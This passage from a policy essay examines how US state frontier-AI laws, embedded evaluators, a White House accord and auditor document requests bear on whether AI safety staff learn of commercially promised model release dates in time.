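SB 53 also protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably includes most people who test models for dangerous abilities. Their employer may not punish them for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another protected employee who has authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers.

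Not knowing why a model is due in May doesn't meet either condition. A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In the phone launch, approved payments stop at $50, so more than 20 million of the 40 million owners would have to lose the full amount in one incident to pass $1 billion. But if the company had promised in its framework to explain release dates, an evaluator could report a failure to do so as a breach of the law.

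SB 53's whistleblower protections may not cover the person who knows about a hidden deadline. A salesperson who negotiated the phone maker's contract, for example, would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't include journalists among the people to whom an employee can safely report.

Large developers must let protected employees report these concerns anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on any investigation. Officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except for anyone a report accuses. At that pace, if an evaluator complained on 12 May, the directors might not hear about it until after the release on 20 May.

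An employee who sues over retaliation must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. If an evaluator reports a hidden deadline and the company fires them for copying the contract that proved it, the case could depend on whether the company normally fired people for copying contracts.

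SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A federal agency that wanted a model by September might therefore be able to require secrecy terms that override some of the law's protections. A government deadline is one of the commercial reasons for a release date that safety staff are least likely to hear about in full.

### Illinois and New York

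The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses much of California's wording. The duties to whistleblowers begin on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (July 2026), by the law firm Skadden, described the audit requirement as unique to Illinois.

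Each large developer will have to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect trade secrets, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and require confidentiality. It therefore can't automatically refuse to show the auditor a contract by calling it a trade secret.

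It is harder to say whether the auditor needs to see the contract at all. The auditor checks compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, and assesses internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". An auditor could argue that a safety lead who learned of a promise only after the company had made it was not properly empowered. The developer could reply that empowerment means authority to carry out the framework, and that nothing in the framework depends on the contract. That reply would fail if the framework contained the model clause, because nobody could check compliance with the clause without seeing the contract and its dates.

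The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer could redact the phone maker's name and still publish the date the safety lead learned the terms.

Privately held developers will also have to tell the state who owns 5% or more of them. This would reveal a partner that is also a large shareholder, but not what the developer had promised that partner.

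The Illinois law includes whistleblower protection and an internal reporting process, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that, unlike California's law, it doesn't itself let employees sue. New York's law doesn't either. Employees in Illinois may still be able to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law extends to reports of AI safety violations.

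New York has delayed enforcement of its RAISE Act until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers will have to publish a transparency report before or when they release a model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) cover transparency, reporting and violations, but not audits or whistleblowers.

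The act also gives a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office might try to require developers to record when safety staff learned each release date, but a developer could challenge such a rule as going beyond the act.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with continuing access, and so could learn about a release date while there is still time to change it. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to admitting them. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

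No public terms appear to promise these evaluators access to partner contracts or release schedules. ITPro has since reported that OpenAI signed a safety agreement with four firms, but an auditor should read the agreement before assuming that it grants either kind of access.

An evaluator with a desk and a company account might still see only the discussions about testing. Before starting work, the evaluator should get written permission to see the launch calendar, the list of planned integrations and any promise that affects the release date. The company could reasonably withhold a partner's name, particularly from someone who also works for a rival. It should not make the evaluator's fee depend on the findings, a rule Illinois applies to auditors. Murrie's experiment with forensic experts suggests that some bias may remain even then.

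On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

A company could treat written notice to the safety lead of every promised release date as an internal control. But it could also adopt controls that cover only testing and security, and nobody could take it to court under the accord for leaving out release dates. The accord probably won't replace the Illinois audits. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of its own rules only if that document requires equivalent audits.

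### What an auditor should request

To test access after a launch, an auditor needs dated records of when the company set the date, when safety staff learned of it, and what they were told. A request for "all documents about the release date" could produce thousands of messages and hide the few that matter. For the phone launch, the auditor could ask for:

1. the first document that mentions 20 May, or any period that includes it, and every document that later changed the date
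2. drafts and final versions of every promise to an outside organisation that affected the date, with the times at which people sent and signed them
3. the full text of every message, invitation or briefing that told safety staff about the date or the reason for it
4. the list of people read in to the project, with the date each one joined, and the log of who opened the contract
5. every version of the test plan, and a list of the tests that staff shortened, postponed or dropped
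6. any request for more time, with the reply
7. the approval record, any exemption, and the account of the decision that the company sent to the AI Office.

The auditor can then put the main records in order.

| Date | Record | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Email from the head of sales to the phone maker | The company promised 20 May |
| 2 April | Calendar invitation to safety staff | They reached level 1 on the access scale |
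| 8 April | Final test plan | They chose the tests knowing only the date |
| 6 May | Briefing on the phone maker's terms | They reached level 3 |
| 14 May | Approval record | The reviewers approved the release |

The company's safety staff learned the terms 12 weeks after the promise and four weeks after they had settled the test plan. The company could still truthfully say that the staff knew the terms before the approval, and an auditor who asked only whether they knew by the release date would miss the delay.

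Records don't always show who knew about the deal, because someone may receive a briefing without reading it or hear about the deal in conversation. The auditor should compare the records with interviews and ask for logs from the original system, since copying a file can change its date. If lawyers withhold a document as confidential legal advice, its date and list of recipients may still help show who could have known about the deal.

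When records are missing, the auditor should mark the access level as unknown rather than level 0. Executives may have explained everything in a meeting where nobody took notes, as was reportedly often the case at senior meetings on Google's Dragonfly project. The auditor should also check whether the company kept better records for similar launches.

Under the Illinois law, a developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a model and for five years afterward, but the audit rules don't require it to keep the messages an auditor would need. A company should therefore turn off automatic deletion in the relevant channels as soon as anyone proposes a release date.

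### Outside checks and inside knowledge

Some people may think that outside checks matter more than what safety staff know, because leaders can overrule staff who only advise, however much they know. Carpenter's FDA figures also suggest that knowing about a deadline doesn't remove its pressure, and an evaluator may own shares in the company or worry about being fired. An auditor in Illinois will have no financial interest in the developer, which will have to publish part of the auditor's report. The Commission can order a recall.

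But outsiders often rely on insiders to tell them where to look. Although OpenAI's directors had authority over the whole company, one reportedly learned about Microsoft's test in India from an employee. S&P itself reported its breach of the credit-rating rules to the SEC. An auditor who has never heard of the phone maker can't ask for its contract by name, and a promise the head of sales made by telephone may not be recorded anywhere.

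Outside checks can also come too late. An annual auditor might examine the phone launch months after 40 million people had received the assistant, whereas a safety lead who knew the terms in February could have asked for a different contract. An auditor who examined three of the company's 12 launches that year, chosen at random, would have a 75% chance of missing the phone launch. The possibility of an audit might still make executives more careful with all 12.

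Internal access is therefore more useful for preventing a bad release, while outside checks are better at exposing a company that has broken its own rules. A company that can set up only one at first should start by telling its safety lead in writing about every promised release date, because an auditor will later need those notices as evidence. Without outside checks, though, executives could send vague notices, or stop sending them, and face no consequences. A regulator with few staff could start by asking each large developer when its safety lead learned the reason for the latest model's release date, and requesting the message that proves it.
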